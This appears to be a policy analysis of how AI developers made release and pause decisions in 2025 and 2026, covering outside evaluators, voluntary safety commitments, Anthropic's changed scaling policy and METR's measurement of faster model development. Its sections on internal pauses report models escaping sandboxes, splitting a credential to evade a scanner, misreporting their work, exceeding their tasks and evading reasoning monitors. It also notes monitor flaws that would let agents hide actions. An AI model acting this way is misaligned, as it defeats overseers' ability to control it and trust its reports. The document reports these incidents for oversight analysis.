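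Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in that it did not release the version Apollo had tested. But it had no Apollo test results for the final model. It inferred from its own, similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That may well be true, and Anthropic had reasonable doubts about Apollo's tests, most of which included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". Still, repeating the tests would have shown whether the repairs had fixed the problems Apollo found.

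Anthropic might have made the same repairs without Apollo, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo's advice affected the release. The public learned of the advice because Anthropic printed it in the system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the launch. Fortune also noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing model cards late or not at all. If Apollo had given the same advice to a developer that published no card, customers would probably never have heard of it.

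Outside testers may have had more influence on the safeguards. Several told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3, which it calls a significant investment. But Anthropic's own tests also supported stricter protections, and the system card doesn't show how much each set of findings influenced the decision.

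### What reviewers changed in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the experiments in which it had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

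The reviewers paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have decided whether a model counted as dangerous. OpenAI corrected the test, trained the model on more material of the same kind, and added a new test whose answers the model could not have seen.

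OpenAI rejected two proposals on ordinary technical grounds. It declined to drop ProtocolQA, arguing that the test measured something the others did not. It also declined to rerun all the tests with a better scaffold, because it expected little extra gain.

OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while the categories in METR (2025) add up to 8. The difference is presumably the request for clear criteria for the "High" danger level, which METR counted as only partly met. OpenAI first described its holistic process and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it didn't reveal what they were or how it had chosen and registered them. So METR could improve the measurement, but it didn't know what result would have stopped the release.

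OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

Rival developers' releases also affected the decision. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, a model OpenAI had classed as below "High". In biology, they were at most marginally better than other open-weight models. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. After including them in the comparison, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could do with open models in biology.

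For a single release, it is sound to argue that a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer argues this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and an accurate evaluation of one model can't prevent that.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more than its framework required. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it held a 24-hour internal alignment review, its first for any model. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the model then found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give the model only to a few partners, who would use it to defend computer systems.

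Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict the model's release to what it learned about hacking in its own tests. It explains in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the safety framework. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, with substantial uncertainty about new chemical and biological weapons. Government bodies and other outside groups had also tested the model, and Anthropic included their results in its overall assessment.

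The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales when no rule requires it to. It is weaker evidence of slower development, because Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout, including for research, while rivals and customers could not. Anthropic could also lift the restriction whenever it chose. It later developed the Claude Fable models to offer capabilities at this level more widely, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

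The system card also supports the case for outside review. In it, Anthropic acknowledged discovering oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and overestimate how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic wasn't confident that it had found all such problems.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI still released the model in stages, giving a limited group of organisations access from 3 September and promising access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers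 received the full hacking capabilities.

OpenAI made the rating and chose the stages. Outside evaluators had tested the model but were given little time, and AISI published its supply-chain findings only after the release had begun. A staged release gives outsiders a chance to object only if each stage lasts longer than outsiders need to publish. These stages lasted days, so they could limit misuse of the hacking capabilities but left little time for public scrutiny.

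OpenAI was stricter with the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised task without checking back.

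Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model gave up less easily when a task became difficult, and that this persistence makes a model more useful but may also make it more inclined to ignore its limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished product for safety reasons. OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its own staff reported a problem, so internal safety teams can influence releases. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that misreports its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but worked well.

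The delay was also short. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.2 Astra in October and released it in mid-November, two to seven weeks late. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

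GPT-6.2 Astra thus had what sounded like a milder version of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. It may have been much better than GPT-6.1, which would justify releasing it. But Jain had described the standard only in words, and no results for GPT-6.1 have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI tolerated more of the fault.

### Pauses inside the companies

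Companies also stopped internal work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. After its usual tests, OpenAI let staff use the model under monitoring. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly.

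In another task, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the complete credential never passed through the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that checks sequences of actions rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

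OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before publication. The attack happened during a hacking test rather than in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI's statement can still be true, but a safeguard in one part of the company evidently did not protect the others.

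Longer pauses followed in August. Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations was a sensible precaution, but it also reduced testing.

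OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work to offline environments during the pause and had AI agents try to break out of them.

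The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

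OpenAI both started and ended this pause, and it didn't announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

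A developer could give outsiders a larger role in the next pause without letting them veto releases. For example, it could promise not to restart until an evaluator had tested the repairs and published a short summary of the results. This would probably lengthen the pause by days rather than months, and would make it harder for a company under pressure from rivals to declare a problem solved too early.

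### Releases that did not wait for outside results

Most outside reviews of company practices have come out too late to affect the release of the models they discuss. METR's *Updates* dates its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to 20 October and 5 November. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage appeared in October 2025, five months after Opus 4 went on sale. Its account of its work on gpt-oss came out the same month, though OpenAI had already used the recommendations.

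METR published a summary of its pre-release tests on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Customers could consider the findings from the start, but they could not use them to argue for a delay, because the findings came out only when the model did.

When findings are published late, only the developer can act on them in time. A board or a government could also act if it received the findings at the same time as the developer's managers. This would not require any change in what the public sees.

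### What prompted each decision

The table breaks down the evidence developers or reporters have disclosed for each decision. "Main" marks what appears to have prompted the decision, and "some" marks evidence the developer says it used.

| Decision | Outside finding | Internal test | Real incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Some | Main | None known | Anthropic changed the training and then released the model |
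| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Some | Main | None known | OpenAI improved its tests and then released the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Some | Main | None known | Only selected partners got the model |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | None known | Missed the problem | Main | Internal use stopped until OpenAI had added safeguards |
| OpenAI's pauses, August 2026 | None known | Unclear | Main | Some training stopped for two weeks; the largest run also waited |
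| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | None known | Unclear | Main | Some tests and training stopped for weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Main | Unclear | Access came in stages, with limits on hacking |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | None known | None known | Main | Most work on the strongest models stopped for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known | Main | None known | OpenAI shelved the model |

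None of the nine decisions was made mainly because of an outside finding. Internal tests led to the restrictions on models that were ready for release, and real incidents led to the pauses in training or internal use. Outsiders had their best-documented effect on gpt-oss, where they improved the tests but did not change OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Developers sometimes hold back when the law doesn't require it, but in the known cases they acted mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves or on incidents they could hardly ignore. These decisions don't show whether developers would hold back because an evaluator told them to. There is also no public case in which an evaluator advised against releasing a finished model and the developer released it unchanged.

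The table probably understates what evaluators achieve. A developer that expects METR to test its model may look harder for faults beforehand, leaving METR with nothing to find. Outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack were also at OpenAI around the time of the August pauses, and may have influenced the company in conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote many of the accounts behind the table, and a company would usually rather report that it found a fault itself than credit someone else.

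Some of the evidence is confidential. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary of the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also asked METR to remove a comparison between a draft and the final version of the gpt-oss paper, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 treat anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval to publish it. An assessor whose findings persuaded OpenAI to withhold a model would therefore need permission to publish them. The agreements of autumn 2026 have different terms, but Transluce still can't publish results about internal-only models.

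Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a reply to each assessment, listing the recommendations they will adopt, and later report their progress. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, so readers can count the recommendations it accepted. If developers did the same for advice about release dates, including advice they rejected, outsiders could see when an evaluator had asked for a delay and whether the developer had agreed.

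## Scored promises: how far developers kept earlier commitments

Developers have made public safety promises since 2023, long enough for researchers to score how well they kept them. The researchers had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the commitments. The first was to red-team models, which means having both employees and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour. Companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their models' weights, reward outsiders who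 report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model if the testers found something alarming. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release its best model without having to test it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

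The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 again included outside red-teaming, but each company also agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that, in extreme cases, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as particularly welcoming the commitment to halt.

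On paper, this is the promise that a pacing norm needs. But the companies would write the thresholds themselves, with some input from governments, and it is hard to show that a company has crossed a vague threshold.

### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and asked them about all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers answered each question independently, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A yes meant they had found enough public evidence.

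The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, one question behind OpenAI. The results for particular promises are more informative than the ranking:

| Promise | Result for the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 passed |
| Help users identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average |
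| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight scored zero |
| Protect the model's weights | 17% on average; eleven scored zero |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |
| Share non-public information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |
| Help citizens understand the technology | Nobody passed |

The 92 per cent figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84 per cent. For protecting model weights, the paper's abstract gives 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 is consistent with the individual companies' scores.

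OpenAI and Anthropic received passing scores for sharing information with the government because they had agreed to let the US institute test their models. A year and a half after the first companies signed the commitments, the other 14 companies had shown no comparable arrangement.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, even though it may have good security reasons for keeping quiet. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that undercut them. Meta received a passing score for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

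The questions also left a lot of room for judgement. The two researchers agreed on 76 per cent of their initial answers, which they call substantial. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about 50 per cent. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on a score. Even so, a gap of one or two questions between companies means little.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. Every company reports what its models can do, and would have done so anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months what they did for each commitment, and identify which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

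### Grades for safety in general

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, is broader. Its July 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the grades, based on company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table covers the five American and British-American developers most relevant here. It shows each developer's overall grade, which averages all six areas, and its grades in four of those areas.

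| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Existential safety covers how well a company has prepared to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. The top three companies all got their worst grade in this area and their best in information sharing. The areas count equally, so a company can raise its overall grade as much by publishing more as by preparing better for its most dangerous models.

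Two of the indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, so a company could lose credit simply for disagreeing with the policy.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition, after failing to return the survey for the first time since the index began. Its safety practices may have got worse, or the experts may have had less to go on. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

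OpenAI's result shows how much this method can miss. The index placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broad tests and its work with outside testers, in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade may have been a fair judgement of how OpenAI tested its products, but readers got no warning from it about agents that OpenAI was running internally, which the experts could not see.

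If customers or governments start to rely on these scores, companies will have a reason to hire people to write documents. A developer that publishes a candid 100-page account of a weak monitoring system will score higher than one that has a good system and says nothing about it. The scores resemble the Gujarat audits without the back-checks, because nobody repeats the measurement.

Still, scoring can lead companies to disclose information they otherwise wouldn't. When the institute released its previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Disclosure also lets outside evaluators check whether a company follows its own procedures, which they can't do if the company never described them.

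### How far safety frameworks spread

The easiest Seoul promise to check is that signatories would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three companies had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, according to that month's edition.

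The number of frameworks quadrupled in under a year, which is a real success for a voluntary norm, but the growth then stopped. METR's December 2025 edition still counts twelve, though 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, and those that missed it faced few consequences.

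METR's comparison covers the frameworks' contents, such as the dangers they address, the security measures they promise and the conditions for stopping work. METR says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance, and counting frameworks can't show whether anyone follows them. The Future of Life Institute's experts thought the newer frameworks were more complete, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

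A count also misses changes for the worse. Anthropic has had a framework since September 2023, so the company appears in every edition, even though the framework no longer contains its best-known promise.

### The life of Anthropic's pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Many people took this as a firm promise to stop.

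The pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic lists the other changes on its website.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
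| May 2025 | 2.2 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic removes the pledge to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause |

Anthropic did keep some demanding commitments in the policy. It built classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons and activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as the policy required. It says the policy led it to do this work. In October 2024 it also disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some standard elicitation techniques out of other tests.

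After completing tests three days late, Anthropic extended the permitted interval from three months to six. The delay was trivial, and the company's argument that the shorter interval led to rushed work is plausible. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but the effect of both is that the company rarely breaks a rule, since it can adjust the rule first.

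The largest change came at a similar moment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the requirement into a recommendation to the industry. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the requirement, and the company had already promised sabotage reports on its stronger models. But outsiders never got to see the old rule applied.

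### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) adds three more reasons:

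- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out.
- No company could meet the highest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called the strictest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible".
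- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

These problems are serious, but not all of them are reasons to drop the pledge. If the developer has an incentive to misjudge an ambiguous threshold, it could let an outside evaluator judge it. Version 3.0 instead requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has also removed information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

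Critics focused on the people who had relied on the promise. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that the company broke its word and made future agreements harder to reach, both between companies and with governments. A second post on thezvi concludes that the new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

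Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, then came to see it as the more honest option. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund also say they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. That two broadly sympathetic specialists doubted the old pledge is probably the most damaging point about it, because in an assurance game a promise to pace development helps only if rivals believe it.

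The change also fits poorly with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul. Version 3.0 explicitly allows the company, with approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, but if that reply is sufficient, the Seoul promise to halt never bound any of the companies that signed it.

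### A promise that depends on rivals

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

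Neither category covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic had said it expected such a race, which is also the situation in which a pause would hurt it most. The second commitment is particularly fragile because it depends on every competitor. If there were four, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of making a convincing case, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time.

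Conditional promises can sustain restraint in a repeated game, and they avoid the weakness of the old pledge, which restrained only the developer that kept it. But they depend on evidence about rivals, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough to tell whether a condition applies. Evaluators working inside several companies could supply some of that evidence. Even so, a developer can wait indefinitely for proof of its rivals' safeguards.

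The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors as the reason. Williams and Freund had worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The institute's index doesn't establish who influenced whom, and all four companies faced the same pressure. The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause without specifying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

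Anthropic did slow down later in 2026, though no rule required it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to allow time for work on security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei had pushed back training the next model, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. According to Nolan, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

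Losing the pledge evidently did not stop Anthropic from delaying a model, but the company alone now decides when the delay has achieved its purpose. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place.

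### Which promises spread

Safety frameworks, system cards and some outside testing became normal among the leading developers before any general law required them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months. Twelve companies had frameworks by March 2025, when the main pressure still came from the Seoul summit and from other companies. Later updates to the frameworks are weaker evidence for voluntary norms because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, companies were by then approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

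*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers hiring as an explanation for how good practices spread. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He gives no figures and has an obvious stake in the story, but developers do compete hard for a small number of researchers. That competition could also work against a long pause if researchers prefer to work on the best models.

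Most of the promises that spread took little money or effort to keep. Describing a model's abilities helps advertise it, and a framework takes some staff time until a threshold applies. But money and effort don't fully explain which promises spread. Rewards for reporting flaws are inexpensive, yet half of the White House signatories showed no evidence of offering them for AI. Anthropic put a lot of work into its classifiers against biological misuse, but it says some other companies have built similar ones.

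A better explanation is that developers keep the promises that still let them release their models on time. Classifiers cost money, but the developer can still sell the product, and a rival without them gains little advantage. A pause gives the rival weeks or months to advance. Through 2025 and 2026, the leading developers kept adding safeguards like classifiers while they weakened their promises to stop. If this is right, the success of safety frameworks is good evidence that voluntary norms can make developers spend more on safety, but not that they can make developers wait.

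## Did development slow after the pledges of autumn 2026?

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed slower progress, which developers had been least willing to promise. METR was already inside Anthropic at the time, measuring how quickly the company's models were improving. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as before. Most of METR's evidence predates the pledges, so it is weak evidence that they failed.

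### Which pledges asked for slower progress

Employees had raised the idea in July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to an Associated Press story on KSL, he called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If each model helps build the next, new models may arrive faster and faster, leaving people less time to check each one.

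According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but his pledge was to match Anthropic on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind among the supporters.

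The essay called for slower progress, but the firm commitments that followed were about giving evaluators access. Outsiders can see whether evaluators are working inside a company, and on what terms, but they can't easily tell whether the company is developing models more slowly than it otherwise would have. The companies had not agreed on how to measure such a slowdown.

The White House Accord of 29 September dealt only with oversight. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could comply fully while speeding up development. That probably helps explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign even though neither company's head supports a general slowdown. Trump also signed, three days after saying that the country was "not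 going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's assessment was not a response to the pledges. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, wrote that the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In the same statement, carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he distinguished this work from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

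METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Together they amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Long extracts from METR's report on the blog thezvi list what Anthropic gave them, including:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- figures on training compute (the computing power that goes into training) and on the efficiency of its algorithms;
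- headcount, and records crediting progress to particular staff;
- surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them and could not run back-checks like those in Gujarat.

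The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single test to measure both. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, for instance, the acceleration would be 1.9 times.

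The data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR knew when most employees got access to each model, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The newer internal models made a lasting increase in that rate more plausible. An outsider relying on public releases would have had to wait months for that evidence.

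### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

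Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared this view. The finding wasn't what they had expected, which makes it a little more credible. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress usually depends on growing computing power and becomes harder over time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

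| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |

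The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions about task difficulty. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be much harder than the rest, recent models that solve them seem to have improved more. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone cannot show that the rate doubled.

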